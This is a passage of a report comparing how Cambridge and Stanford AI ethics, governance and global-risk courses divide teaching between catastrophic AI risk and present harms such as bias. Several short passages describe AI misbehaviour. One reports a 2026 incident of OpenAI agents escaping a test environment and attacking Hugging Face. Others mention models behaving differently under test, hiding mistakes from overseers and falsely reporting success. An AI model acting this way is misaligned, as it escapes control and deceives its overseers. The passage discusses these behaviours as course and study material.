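These objections matter less if the aim is to teach students how a race might work. But a good game can make an outcome feel plausible whether or not it is likely, and one of CSER's stated aims is to make radically transformative AI and its risks "feel more plausible" to groups that include students of AI governance. In 2019 the designers warned that the game assumed fairly rapid progress, and said they stressed this in every debrief. The final week of the Cambridge module gave students a full class to challenge that assumption.

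The choice of roles also affects how students encounter AI ethics. Everyone plays a powerful actor, and Avin and colleagues acknowledge that the game leaves out the perspectives of marginalised people. In the 2019 rules, one measure, "world chaos", captured many of the harms of AI. A player acting as a company's chief executive might notice that a biased product had raised the score, but nobody plays a job applicant whom the product rejected. The modules "Gender and AI" and "Race, Colonialism and AI" covered these perspectives much more fully. Taking Intelligence Rising with one of them would have been better than taking either module alone, but CFI did not require students to combine them.

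It is also unclear how closely the findings of Gruetzemacher and colleagues match what happened in Cambridge, because CFI's summary of the module describes the game's format but not how the students' games went.

### Essays on any subject

Electives carry no marks of their own. CFI meant them to support the essays and the dissertation, and students choose the subjects of those with their supervisors. The number and lengths of the pieces have changed since 2023–24:

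| Piece of work | 2023–24, maximum words | 2026 description, maximum words |
|---|---|---|
| Critical Analysis Essay | 3,000 | None |
| First Research Essay | 5,000 | 4,000 |
| Second Research Essay | 7,000 | 8,000 |
| Dissertation | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Total | 27,000 | 24,000 |

Under the older arrangement, students had one hour of supervision for the first essay, two for the second, three for the third and four for the dissertation. They still get ten hours in total. The dissertation now counts for half the final mark, and students also give an assessed presentation.

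*MPhil in Ethics of AI, Data & Algorithms*, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's 2026 description for prospective students, presents this freedom as one of the degree's attractions. The assessments are not tied to modules, so students can research anything within the programme's scope. A student can therefore write everything on one agenda.

Under the current rules, two students could earn the same degree with very different work. One could write essays on bias in hiring software and facial recognition in schools, then a dissertation on how people can appeal against automated decisions. The other could write essays on tests for help with biological weapons and on reporting serious AI accidents, then a dissertation on how countries could verify a treaty limiting AI development. The required parts of the course include no planned teaching on catastrophic risk, so the first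 student could miss such teaching by avoiding the relevant electives. The second student would be taught AI ethics in the core module but would not have written an essay or dissertation on it.

Students therefore don't have to address either catastrophic risk or bias, privacy and power in their assessed work. The only compulsory contact with either agenda is in the core module, which teaches AI ethics. Students need a supervisor who knows the field, which limits their choice of topic somewhat in practice. But ethicists, AI evaluators and an existential-risk researcher all taught on the degree in 2023–24, so this need not have pushed a student to combine the two agendas.

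The seminars on work in progress may do more to bring the agendas together. If both hypothetical students were in the same year, the first would hear the second explain treaty verification and could ask why the risk deserves so much attention. The second could also face questions about who would bear the burden of the treaty. A coder cannot count these exchanges in advance, since their content depends on who enrols and what they write about. CFI's course pages list no dissertation titles, so there is no public record of how students have divided between the two agendas.

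### What changed by 2026

The University of Cambridge's public description of the MPhil has moved towards catastrophic risk. In an earlier summary, the university presented the degree as preparation for debates on the ethical and societal impacts of AI, without mentioning safety or long-term risk. Its overview for students starting in October 2027 lists ethics, governance, safety and evaluation among the areas the programme has covered, and also mentions large-scale risks and benefits, and near-term and longer-term consequences.

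CFI's own description for the same intake lists nine topic areas, one of which, "AI Safety and Long-Term Risk", explicitly includes catastrophic and existential risks. The area also covers alignment, human oversight of AI, tests of what systems can do, and ways of reasoning about how AI might develop. One of the opening questions for applicants is whether AI could set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build ever more capable successors.

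At the level of advertised themes, then, the strict share is one in nine, or 11%. It rises to two in nine, or 22%, under the broad rule if "Evaluation and Measurement of AI" counts on the same grounds as the evaluation elective did. Neither figure measures teaching, because a topic area isn't a module and CFI does not give the areas equal time. Many of the areas also resemble modules that already existed in 2023–24:

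| Topic area in the 2026 description | Closest module in 2023–24 |
|---|---|
| Foundations of AI | None, though the core module covered the history of AI |
| AI Ethics and Philosophy | The core module; Ethics of AI Prediction |
| AI Safety and Long-Term Risk | Evaluation of AI Systems and Intelligence Rising, in part |
| AI Governance and Policy | Intelligence Rising, in part |
| Geopolitics and International Affairs of AI | Intelligence Rising |
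| Evaluation and Measurement of AI | Evaluation of AI Systems; Ethical Considerations in Machine Learning and Machine Intelligence |
| AI, Society and Culture | Theories of Socio-digital Design, in part |
| Power, Inequality, and Critical Perspectives | Gender and AI; Race, Colonialism and AI |
| Digital Minds and the Moral Status of AI | Artificial sentience and the Robot Rights debate |

The new safety heading may therefore partly cover teaching that already existed. A student from the 2023–24 year, quoted by the University of Cambridge, already described the group's common vocabulary as "rooted in AI ethics and safety". But that year's module list did not name alignment or human oversight of AI, so a class devoted to either would be new.

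The degree's description has changed, but whether students now hear more about catastrophic risk in class is still unknown. CFI's public course pages do not include the module lists for 2024–25, 2025–26 and 2026–27, which would settle the question. According to the 2026 description, modules and emphases vary from year to year, and the centre will confirm the teachers nearer the start of the course.

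Beyond changes to wording and essay lengths, the 2026 description adds a recommended technical module on how AI systems work. This could help students follow arguments about alignment, which often depend on how developers train a model. But the module is optional, and an introduction to machine learning need not cover catastrophic risk.

According to the description, the teaching also includes debates, group projects, and simulations of subjects such as international negotiations over AI. The 2023–24 list already included a simulation, Intelligence Rising. The debates are to cover current controversies in AI policy and ethics. They could connect the two agendas directly if students had to argue about which risks deserve more attention, but the description does not mention that question.

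Students can now also combine their electives, essays and dissertation into a "stream" and list it on their CVs. CFI's three examples are "AI Safety & Governance", "Ethics, Justice & Society" and "Policy & Regulation". The first includes the risks of a fast take-off (a very sudden rise in AI capabilities), and the second includes fairness, accountability and critical theory. Students can define their own streams, so one on fairness in AI safety would be possible. Still, the examples make it easy to specialise in one agenda, and being able to list a stream on a CV may give students a reason to do so.

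The requirements have barely changed. The core module is still called "Introduction to the Ethics of AI, Data and Algorithms", and CFI summarises it as an introduction to AI ethics and society. Students must still attend at least four of eight electives. If CFI offered a new elective on existential risk in 2027–28 alongside successors to Evaluation and Intelligence Rising, three of the eight electives would count under the broad rule. A student choosing four at random would then have a 7% chance of missing the subject, down from 21%, but a student who wanted to avoid it could choose four of the other five. To ensure that every student covered the subject, CFI would have to include it in the core module or in at least five of the eight electives.

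## Cambridge's separate degrees in global risk and professional AI ethics

Students who want more teaching on catastrophic risk than the ethics MPhil requires can apply for CSER's MPhil in Global Risk and Resilience, while working professionals can take CFI's MSt in AI Ethics and Society. The Institute for Technology and Humanity offers these degrees through separate centres, so students of AI ethics may learn little about catastrophic risk, and vice versa, unless something connects the two subjects.

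### The MPhil in Global Risk and Resilience

In a 2024 University of Cambridge job advertisement, *Assistant Professor (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk)*, CSER called this MPhil the world's first full-time postgraduate course in existential risk studies and said it planned to admit the first students in October 2025. AI is only one part of the degree, which deals with large-scale risk "regardless of cause", according to the university's *7 course(s) offered in the Institute for Technology and Humanity*.

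An early outline by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk named five risk drivers, or sources of danger: AI, biosecurity, environmental change, global natural catastrophes, and nuclear security. Students were also to study risk multipliers, which are conditions that make a danger worse, such as distrust between governments during a pandemic.

The plan has changed since then. The University of Cambridge now describes a degree with different module titles and twice as many compulsory electives:

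| Part of the degree | CSER's early outline | Description for 2027 entry |
|---|---|---|
| First core module | A Transdisciplinary Introduction to Existential Risk Studies | Fundamentals of Global Risk and Resilience |
| Second core module | An Interdisciplinary Survey of Risk Drivers, Multipliers, and Mitigation Challenges | Frontiers in Global Risk and Resilience |
| Electives | At least two | At least four |
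| Foresight | A group exercise on one aspect of global risk | An eight-hour module, Futures Methodologies |
| Essays | Two of up to 5,000 words | The same two, plus one of 2,500 words on futures methods |
| Dissertation | Up to 12,000 words | Up to 12,000 words |

Foresight is the structured study of possible futures. A group might write several scenarios for the next 20 years and look for policies that would help in all of them. The early outline had students take part in such an exercise and then evaluate it.

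The core module titles no longer use the word "existential", but the University of Cambridge still lists studying existential risk, and the pitfalls of irresponsible research on it, among the degree's aims. Students also learn to "construct and deconstruct" narratives about global risk, which would help them judge a game like Intelligence Rising.

The two core modules take 24 hours in total and each elective takes six. Including the futures module, the minimum is 56 taught hours, compared with 36 on the ethics MPhil. Both degrees also provide ten hours of individual supervision and seminars in which students present their dissertation research.

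The dissertation counts for half the final mark, the two longer essays for 20% each, and the futures essay and seminar presentation for 5% each. The longer essays must draw on the core modules or electives, whereas students on the ethics MPhil can write about anything within the programme's scope. Even so, a student with suitable electives and supervisors could probably write the dissertation and both longer essays about AI. Together with a presentation on AI, these would make up 95% of the mark. A student could also focus the same work on other risks, such as volcanoes and nuclear war.

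### How much class time AI gets

The university publishes no figure for the hours spent on AI. To compare this degree with the other courses, the strict rule for coding syllabi must count only sessions in which AI causes or worsens the catastrophe. In a course about AI, a session on human extinction almost always concerns AI, but without this condition the rule would count nearly every session of this degree, including those on pandemics.

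This rough estimate assumes that the two core modules are equally long and that the five drivers in CSER's early outline still apply. If one 12-hour module divided its time equally among the drivers, AI would get 2.4 hours. If both did, AI would get 4.8 hours, but that is probably too high because the core modules also have to cover concepts, multipliers and mitigation. One elective on AI would add six hours.

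| Core teaching on AI | Total without an AI elective | Total with one AI elective |
|---|---|---|
| A fifth of one core module | 2.4 hours (4% of 56) | 8.4 hours (15%) |
| A fifth of both core modules | 4.8 hours (9%) | 10.8 hours (19%) |

These figures could be too high or too low. The current aims don't mention AI, so the core modules may now spend less time on it. But the futures module could use AI as its main example, which would add as many as eight hours.

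How much AI a student studies depends heavily on their choice of electives, so the change from two electives to four matters. *Seeking supervisors for the new MPhil in Global Risk and Resilience*, which the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk published shortly before the first term, lists electives in health protection, biosecurity, governance and policy, disaster risk, nuclear security and AI technologies. If there were one elective in each of these six fields, a student choosing two at random would have a 67% chance of missing AI, and a student choosing four would have a 33% chance. A student could still avoid AI by taking four of the other five.

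One of the degree's course directors, Alexandru Marcoci, has worked on methods for managing long-term risks, particularly from AI and other new technologies (University of Cambridge, *Dr Alexandru Marcoci*). The university's 2026 advertisement for a teaching post listed AI first among the areas the programme covers, followed by nuclear risk, pandemics and disasters. The new teacher would lead an elective, but the advertisement didn't specify its subject.

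### Whether present harms appear

The second core module covers risk through social themes, with sessions on topics such as gender, the environment, inequalities and health, according to CSER's call for supervisors. Students may therefore learn to ask who suffers most from a disaster and who has the least power to prepare for it, which are also common questions in AI ethics.

But none of these session titles mentions AI. A class on gender and risk could instead discuss who dies in floods, and one on inequality could discuss which countries get vaccines first. The published aims, outlines and module titles don't mention bias in algorithms, data privacy or automated decisions about individuals. A student could therefore follow the published plan without studying AI's present harms, although a teacher could easily use a biased algorithm as an example in the session on inequality.

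### The MSt in AI Ethics and Society

Many applicants to the MSt work for technology companies, and others come from government, finance, education and health care. The first students started in October 2021. Varsity reported in *University launches UK’s first Master’s degree in responsible use of artificial intelligence* that, at the launch, CFI's executive director, Stephen Cave, contrasted films about AI rising up against humanity with risks such as bias and injustice, which he called "much more immediate than a robot revolt".

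The degree still has that emphasis. The University of Cambridge's *Ethical and social thinking for the age of AI* lists the advertised issues as privacy, surveillance, justice, fairness, algorithmic bias, misinformation, Big Data and responsible innovation. None of the eight counts as catastrophic risk under either the strict or the broad rule.

All students take the same four modules and then write a dissertation:

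| Part | Main content | Length | Share of final mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Module 1: The Nature and History of AI | How AI works, what people use it for, and the measurement of intelligence | 2,000 words | 8% |
| Module 2: Ethical and Societal Challenges | Privacy, fairness, safety, accountability, dignity, and near- and long-term challenges | 4,500 words | 14% |
| Module 3: Governing AI | Policies, codes of practice, impact assessment and activism | 4,500 words | 14% |
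| Module 4: Theories and Methods | Philosophy, history, literary and social research, design, and foresight | 4,500 words | 14% |
| Dissertation | A topic agreed with the supervisor | 15,000 words | 50% |

Students must submit all the work for the four modules and average at least 60 to go on to the dissertation. Each module has a residential week with about 40 hours of teaching, according to the University of Cambridge. That makes about 160 hours over the degree, not counting the online lectures and discussions.

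Module 2 comes closest to catastrophic risk, because one of its seven key areas is "the relationship between the near- and long-term challenges of AI". If CFI divided the residential week equally among the seven areas, this one would get nearly six hours. The course has no electives, so every student would attend them. Neither MPhil lists a compulsory topic that connects the two agendas so directly.

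It is still unclear whether students discuss catastrophe. "Long-term" could refer to loss of human control or to the effect of automation on pensions in 2060. "Safety", another of the seven areas, is just as ambiguous, since it could mean preventing a medical chatbot from recommending the wrong dose. The published outline therefore scores zero under both rules, although this score is less certain than the zero for the list of advertised issues.

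Module 3's coverage is similarly unclear. The university's postgraduate directory lists the prospects for international regulation of AI under this module, but the course's own page does not. Such regulation might limit the development of frontier models, or it might only cover transfers of personal data between countries.

The staff mostly specialise in AI ethics and related subjects. For the 2025 intake, the University of Cambridge listed eight teachers, with interests that included inequality, digital rights, the history of computing and the philosophy of mind. None of their biographies mentions a post at CSER. The course also has guest speakers who are not named in the list, and some of them may have been CSER researchers.

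In 2026 the institute advertised a post, the University of Cambridge's *Teaching Associate in AI and Society/Ethics*, mainly to teach on this degree. It preferred applicants in areas such as political economy, policy studies, or the sociology of AI, including perspectives from theories of gender, race and disability. The post is only temporary cover, so it is weak evidence of the degree's direction, but it fits the rest of the plan.

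Applications for the MSt course that starts on 20 September 2027 close on 25 February 2027. The university plans to take about 65 people and usually receives about four applications for each place.

### Links between the degrees

The institute also awards three PhDs, one run by each centre. CFI's PhD in AI and Society covers ethics, governance, law, and the effects of AI on politics and the economy. Possible subjects include fairness, accountability, and how well societies can prepare for transformative technological change. CSER's PhD in Global Risk and Resilience covers catastrophic risks, including those from AI if a suitable supervisor is available. CHIA's PhD in Human-Inspired Artificial Intelligence is more technical.

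Shared seminars are the strongest link between these programmes. The University of Cambridge lists seminars for all the institute's doctoral students in its description of the PhD in AI and Society. A student working on automated welfare decisions could therefore hear from one working on AI and nuclear weapons. It is not entirely clear how regular the seminars are, because the university also encourages students to organise shared seminars themselves.

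The arrangement looks weaker from CSER's side. According to the University of Cambridge, students on the PhD in Global Risk and Resilience usually have to attend CSER's weekly seminars, but the description of their training does not mention the seminars that the three programmes share. These students will hear about several kinds of catastrophe, but whether they also hear about AI's present harms may depend on the speakers.

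Doctoral students can also audit taught modules:

| Link | Who can use it | Required or optional |
|---|---|---|
| Seminars for all the institute's doctoral students | Students on the PhD in AI and Society, along with those on the other two PhDs | Part of the AI and Society course, but no marks |
| CSER's weekly seminars | Students on the PhD in Global Risk and Resilience | Usually expected |
| Modules from any of the institute's MPhils | Students on the PhD in AI and Society | Optional, if the supervisor agrees |
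| Modules from the MPhil in Global Risk and Resilience or from other departments | Students on the PhD in Global Risk and Resilience | Optional, if the supervisor and module convenors agree |
| The institute's seminars, reading groups and conferences | Students on the MPhil in Global Risk and Resilience | Optional, but encouraged |

CFI's doctoral students may ask to audit relevant modules from all the institute's MPhils, including CSER's. The rule for CSER's doctoral students names their own centre's MPhil and other departments, so it doesn't clearly cover modules at CFI, which is part of the same institute. In practice a convenor could let them attend.

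Master's students have fewer formal links. CSER encourages its MPhil students to attend events across the institute and relevant lectures elsewhere in the university, so someone interested in algorithmic bias can find teaching on it. However, the published rules do not mention taking a CFI elective for credit. MSt students would find it harder to attend extra events or lectures, since they spend only four weeks in Cambridge and usually have jobs.

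Two of the eight people on the MSt list also teach on the ethics MPhil, but both degrees are in AI ethics. Intelligence Rising, which CSER researchers taught to CFI's students in 2023–24, is a better example of a link between the ethics and risk agendas. The University of Cambridge's *Teaching Associate*, a 2025 advertisement for a three-year teaching post at CSER, also included some provision for this kind of work. The duties included contributing to "other educational programmes" and joining the institute's education projects. The advertisement did not specify which programmes, and a teacher who works on two degrees need not bring the subject of one into the other.

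### What separate degrees gain and lose

Separate degrees allow more depth. Everyone on the global-risk MPhil has 24 hours of core teaching before choosing an elective, twice as much as on the ethics MPhil. They can also compare AI with older dangers. A student who has learned how inspectors verify limits on nuclear weapons is better prepared to ask whether anyone could verify limits on AI training, and a course solely about AI would have little time for that background.

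The MSt has the different advantage of a clear audience. A hospital manager who must decide next month whether to buy a diagnostic system may reasonably care more about privacy and accountability than about extinction. The course has four applicants for each place, so the university evidently doesn't need to mention catastrophic risk in its advertising to fill it. But this doesn't show that applicants would object to a few hours on the subject.

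Separating the degrees disadvantages graduates who later need what the other one teaches. Someone with the global-risk MPhil might advise a government to make AI companies monitor every user for attempts to build biological weapons, but may never have studied surveillance or what happens to people whom an automated system wrongly flags. An MSt graduate could approve an AI agent for a bank after careful checks on fairness and privacy without knowing that some models behave differently when they detect a test.

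The links do little to prevent this, because the most formal ones serve doctoral students, who have already chosen a specialism. Many master's students will go straight into jobs where they have to weigh both kinds of risk, but whether they learn about both depends almost entirely on their own initiative. The MSt's topic of near- and long-term challenges would be an exception if its teachers use it to discuss catastrophe.

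The degrees could bring the two agendas into more contact without losing much depth. Electives on both MPhils last six hours and each degree requires at least four, so the university could let students count one from the other MPhil if the timetables allowed. This would be optional, whereas a compulsory six-hour unit on the other agenda would reach every student. The unit would add about 11% to the minimum taught hours of the global-risk MPhil, 17% to those of the ethics MPhil, and 4% to the residential teaching of the MSt.

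## One syllabus for both agendas: Stanford's course on governing AI

Stanford teaches both agendas in one course, "Governing Artificial Intelligence: Law, Policy, and Institutions", whereas Cambridge divides them between modules and degrees. In autumn 2025 the class met for 20 lectures of an hour and a half, or 30 hours in total, compared with 12 for the core module of Cambridge's ethics MPhil. The course had no prerequisites, and students could enrol through law, computer science, communication, political science, global studies or international policy. Some of the course numbers were for undergraduates, so the class was open to undergraduates as well as graduate students.

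The course also appears to be optional. Stanford University's *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the catalogue entry for the computer science version, lists it as one of a set of options that count towards some programmes. Students can therefore graduate from Stanford without taking it.

### Teachers and advertised content

Several teams have taught the course. In spring 2025 the law professors Nathaniel Persily and Florence G'sell taught it with Elizabeth Kelly, a former director of the US AI Safety Institute, the government body then responsible for testing advanced models. That autumn Persily taught it with the computer scientist Sanmi Koyejo, Rob Reich and Anka Reuel, a doctoral student who had helped lead the drafting of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

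Reich has worked on both agendas. His CV lists eight years as faculty director of Stanford's Center for Ethics in Society and a year as senior adviser to the US AI Safety Institute (Reich, 2026).

Neither published description of Stanford Law School's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* mentions catastrophic or existential risk, so the advertised share of the course on these risks is zero under the strict rule. The spring 2025 description mentions privacy, civil rights, national security, weapons and elections, and the autumn version adds that some experts expect AGI within a decade. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative nevertheless recommends the course, alongside classes on biosecurity and nuclear strategy.

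Stanford Law School lists the course again for autumn 2026 with the same four teachers. The listing gives only the title, term and teachers, so it doesn't show whether the lectures have changed. An incident in July 2026 gave the class new material, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Reich, one of the teachers, discussed the attack in an interview with Pinney (2026), in *Professor Rob Reich to serve on Newsom's AI advisory group*, and said that really dangerous possibilities were "no longer in the realm of the hypothetical". He considered better measurement of AI a more lasting remedy than a stronger test environment. The 2026 lectures may not reflect his views.

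### Coding the 20 lectures

The syllabus for *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Persily, Reich and colleagues, 2025) has a summary and a reading list for every lecture. It is much more detailed than the outlines available for Cambridge, so coding it takes less guesswork. In the table, "doubtful" marks lectures that might count under the broad rule.

| Lecture | Subject | Code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Competing visions of the AI transition | Strict and broad |
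| 2 | How governments handled earlier technologies | None |
| 3 | How modern AI systems work | Doubtful |
| 4 | Bias, discrimination and fairness | None |
| 5 | Democracy and disinformation | Shared |
| 6 | Privacy | None |
| 7 | EU law and policy | Broad |
| 8 | US law and policy | Broad |
| 9 | AI governance in the rest of the world | None |
| 10 | Labour, competition and antitrust | None |
| 11 | Hardware, infrastructure and energy | Doubtful |
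| 12 | National security and international governance | Broad |
| 13 | Governance inside AI companies | Broad |
| 14 | Testing AI systems | Doubtful |
| 15 | Data, transparency and access | Doubtful |
| 16 | Copyright and free speech | None |
| 17 | AI agents | Doubtful |
| 18 | What it means to be human in an age of AI | Doubtful |
| 19 | Antitrust and defamation | None |
| 20 | Ethics, existential risks and the future of AI governance | Strict and broad |

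Only lecture 20 has existential risk in its title. Lecture 1 also meets the strict rule, because its summary includes arguments for managing extreme risks and its readings include *AI 2027*, a scenario with two endings, one of which is human extinction.

Four more lectures clearly meet the broad rule. Lectures 7 and 8 cover European and American rules for the most capable models. Lecture 12 includes proposals for international oversight of the computing power used in training, and lecture 13 includes the safety frameworks of the leading laboratories.

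The doubtful lectures touch on a relevant subject but do not concentrate on it. Two of the five readings for lecture 3 explain how developers train a model on preferences, which is a method of alignment, but the lecture's summary is mostly about how neural networks learn. Lecture 11 covers control over computing power along with energy use and pollution. Lecture 14 links tests to decisions about releasing a model, though its readings are mostly about whether benchmarks are any good. Lecture 15 includes the dangers of publishing the weights (the numbers needed to run a copy) of very capable models. Lecture 17 assigns a long report on the risks of many advanced AI systems interacting. Lecture 18 is the most doubtful, since its only clear connection is a five-page article on aligning recommender systems, the programs that choose what people see online.

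The strict count also has a difficulty. Its rule includes required readings, and some of those concern catastrophe although their titles do not mention it. The European code of practice (lecture 7), the California bill SB 53 (lecture 8) and the AI company Anthropic's responsible scaling policy (lecture 13) all deal partly with dangers such as weapons that could cause mass casualties. Counting these readings adds three lectures:

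| Students | Strict, by the syllabus's wording | Strict, by the readings' contents | Broad, clear cases | Broad, with doubtful cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most students, 20 lectures | 2 (10%) | At least 5 (25%) | 6 (30%) | 12 (60%) |
| Law students, 18 lectures | 1 (6%) | At least 4 (22%) | 5 (28%) | 11 (61%) |

The 10% figure is probably the better guide to how much class time goes to catastrophic risk, because a teacher can easily spend 90 minutes on who enforces the European code without discussing the disasters it is meant to prevent. The 60% figure is far too high for that purpose, but it does show how much of the course would be useful to a student already concerned about catastrophic risk.

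Four lectures cover present harms, one each on bias, disinformation, privacy and labour, although the labour lecture also covers competition between companies. Together they make up 20% of the course, twice the share for catastrophic risk on a strict count. Neither agenda dominates, because most of the other lectures are about the institutions and laws that might deal with both.

The readings are less balanced. The teachers assigned 128, not counting supplementary texts and repeats. Only one has "existential risk" in its title, a 13-page review of the evidence by the researcher Rose Hadshar. The bias lecture alone has 218 pages of reading, all on fairness.

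### Where the readings answer each other

The best pairing is in lecture 1, for which students read *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*, the latter by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In *AI 2027*, AI takes over AI research, so progress speeds up until machines far surpass people within a few years. Narayanan and Kapoor instead compare AI to electricity, a powerful technology that took decades to change the economy because factories had to reorganise around it.

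Much of the disagreement is about what limits the speed of change. If the limit is research, AI that does research could remove it, but a cleverer model may not help much if the limit is how fast hospitals, courts and companies can adopt new tools. Both sides could also be right, with very fast progress inside a few laboratories and slow change everywhere else. Misuse would still be a danger in that case, because terrorists could use AI before hospitals adopt it.

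A third reading, by the policy researcher Helen Toner, sets out the unresolved debates about AI's future and gives students some help comparing the other two, which together run to 112 pages. The optional readings add a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen in favour of faster technological progress and, on the other side, a paper on extreme risks by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and others.

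This pairing gives students the case for and against expecting a catastrophe, but it does not compare catastrophe with discrimination or surveillance. A student could side with Narayanan and Kapoor without learning anything about bias. Narayanan also co-wrote the fairness textbook in lecture 4, so a teacher could ask whether people who study present harms have reasons to doubt the more dramatic forecasts.

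Lecture 8 has a narrower pairing on compute thresholds, which are legal rules that apply to a model only if its training used more than a set amount of computation. In one reading, the computer scientist Sara Hooker stresses the limits of these thresholds, since developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with less computation. Another, co-written by the policy researcher Lennart Heim, treats them as a useful first filter for models that need closer inspection. The dispute also matters for present harms, because a small model that screens job applications could treat thousands of people unfairly and still fall far below the threshold. The summary doesn't mention this problem, so students might hear about thresholds only as a way to control the largest models.

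The readings for lecture 15 come closest to a three-sided argument between the agendas. One weighs the risks and benefits of publishing highly capable models, another examines the effects of open models on society, and a third argues that systems advertised as "open" are often closed in practice. Students have to weigh the chance that criminals will misuse a public model against the power that a few companies gain by keeping every good model to themselves. Concentrated power is a standard concern of AI ethics, and misuse can lead to catastrophe, so a policy on releasing models affects both agendas.

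Lecture 20 also includes two readings that directly disagree. One recommends basing AI policy on scientific evidence, and the other warns of the pitfalls of doing so, including long delays while governments wait for proof. This dispute especially suits a combined course because the two agendas have such different evidence. Researchers can count how often a lending model rejects people from each district, but they have no past cases of extinction caused by AI to study, and a government that waited for one would act too late. On the other hand, if regulators accept weaker evidence for very large harms, almost any frightening story might justify a new law.

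Elsewhere in the course, the two agendas are taught one after the other. Students discuss bias on 1 October, disinformation on 6 October and privacy on 8 October, then move on to European law. The reading list for bias has nothing on catastrophe, and judging by the titles, no reading in the course is mainly about the quarrel between safety and ethics researchers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found a similar compartmentalized coexistence in research papers, but in the course the same students and teachers are present throughout, so anyone can bring up an earlier lecture.

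### A crowded last lecture

Lecture 20 has 90 minutes to cover the topics in its summary, which include existential risk, the end of disease, the idea of AI as a normal technology, the difficulty of putting ethics into code, and public imagination. The 16 readings range from Hadshar's review to "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas", Ursula Le Guin's story about a city whose happiness depends on the misery of one child. The 14 readings with a listed length total 174 pages, not counting the story and a book chapter.

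This lecture may originally have been two. According to Persily and colleagues, its readings are "combined from two previous sessions". The syllabus is dated September but lists a newspaper article from 12 November, so someone revised it during the term. Lecture 19, on antitrust and defamation, mostly repeats readings from lectures 10 and 16. Most likely, the class needed more time for those two subjects, and the teachers made room by merging a session on ethics with one on the future. If so, ethics and the future each lost about half their time, though the number of sessions doesn't show this because the merged lecture still counts as one.

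Law students can finish the course without the lecture on existential risk or most of the general reading on ethics. Both are in lecture 20, one of the last two classes, which fall in the law school's reading period, when students prepare for exams. Persily does not expect law students to attend those two classes.

For these students, lecture 1 is the only one that meets the strict rule by the syllabus's wording. They may also miss up to two lectures and still be eligible for Honors, the top grade. If the excused classes don't count towards those two absences, a law student could miss lecture 1 and never attend a session explicitly about catastrophe. The student could instead miss the lectures on bias and privacy, but avoiding present harms altogether would be harder because the lectures on disinformation and labour would remain.

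Attendance is mandatory for everyone else and counts for 10% of the grade, and staff take a register at the start of each class. A student who attends every class will cover both agendas, but one with good marks on the other 90% could presumably skip a few lectures and still pass.

A simple way to protect the subject would be to swap lecture 20 with one from the middle of the term, such as the one on copyright and free speech. Law students would then hear about existential risk without spending more time in class, but they would miss the copyright lecture, which might matter more to future lawyers.

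### Three assignments, all with a choice of subject

Students from outside the law school complete three pieces of work, each worth 30% of the grade:

| Assignment | What students produce | Deadline in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophy paper | An essay of 3,000 to 3,500 words on what people or institutions ought to do | 17 October |
| Group policy memo | Analysis and recommendations for a specific audience, in groups of up to three | 14 November |
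| Technical governance lab | A plan for testing one capability of an AI model, in 8 to 15 pages | 5 December |

The lab is the most unusual assignment. Students choose an AI capability, identify a risk that matters for policy, criticise the existing tests and design a better one. Their plan must include the test data, the measurements and a way for regulators to use the results. They can earn extra credit by trying the test on a few models.

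Persily and colleagues suggest deception, persuasion and fairness as possible subjects. A student who chose deception might give a model tasks it cannot complete and record how often it falsely reports success. The study could address a present harm, if the model handles refunds for a shop, or catastrophic risk, if the concern is a very capable model hiding its mistakes from the people responsible for controlling it. The test could be nearly identical in both cases, but the student would need different arguments about what failure rate a regulator should accept.

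Fairness, which the class covers in lecture 4, raises a different difficulty because measures of it can conflict. Demographic parity requires a model to approve the same proportion of every group. Equalized odds requires it to be equally accurate for each group, both among people who deserve approval and among those who do not. Suppose 50 of 100 loan applicants in one group would repay, and 20 of 100 in another. A perfect model makes no errors, so it satisfies equalized odds, but it approves 50% of the first group and 20% of the second, which violates demographic parity. More data will not settle which measure to use, so a student testing fairness has to choose one and defend the choice.

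Judging by their brief descriptions, none of the assignments requires students to cover both agendas. As on Cambridge's ethics MPhil, a student could do every piece on present harms or every piece on catastrophic risk. The teachers promised detailed instructions for the first two pieces, which might have narrowed the choice.

Even a student who writes only about catastrophe has to do some ethics for the philosophy paper, because any normative argument about extinction has to deal with questions such as who may impose a risk on whom and what people owe to those not yet born. Every student therefore does some assessed work in ethics in the broad sense, though not necessarily on bias, privacy or labour. Students are not required to write about catastrophe.

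The deadlines also made lecture 20 less likely to influence students' work. Students had handed in the philosophy paper and the policy memo weeks before it, and the lab was due two days after. Most students would have needed lecture 1, their own reading or an existing interest to prompt them to write about existential risk.

Law students work on the policy memo, but it is pass-fail. Their grade comes from a research paper of at least 25 pages, due in January, on any topic within the course, so they can specialise just as freely.

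The course could connect the two agendas through its existing policy memos, each of which could include a page on how the proposal would affect the other agenda's concerns. For example, a group that wanted every model to be open to public inspection would have to consider misuse. This would add little marking, and students could no longer pass without comparing the two kinds of harm.

### The Center for AI Safety's textbook

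A teacher who does not want to assemble 128 readings could use a textbook instead. Hendrycks (2024), in *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, offers one that is free to read online. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit organisation concerned mainly with catastrophic risk. The book has eight chapters in three parts:

| Part | Chapters |
|---|---|
| AI and Societal-Scale Risks | 1. Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks; 2. AI Fundamentals |
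| Safety | 3. Single-Agent Safety; 4. Safety Engineering; 5. Complex Systems |
| Ethics and Society | 6. Beneficial AI and Machine Ethics; 7. Collective Action Problems; 8. Governance |

According to its contents page, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society* opens with a chapter that divides catastrophic risks into malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs. For example, a terrorist might use a model to design a virus, or a company might release a system too early for fear of a rival. Careless laboratory staff might let a dangerous model leak, and a system might pursue goals that its developers never intended. The chapter ends with the connections between these risks. Fear of a rival, for instance, can also make a laboratory careless.

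The middle chapters cover ideas that apply to smaller failures too. One is proxy gaming, in which a system does well on a measurable substitute for what people want. A video site that rewards its algorithm for keeping people watching, for example, might end up promoting material that makes them miserable. The chapter on collective action covers races like the one in Intelligence Rising.

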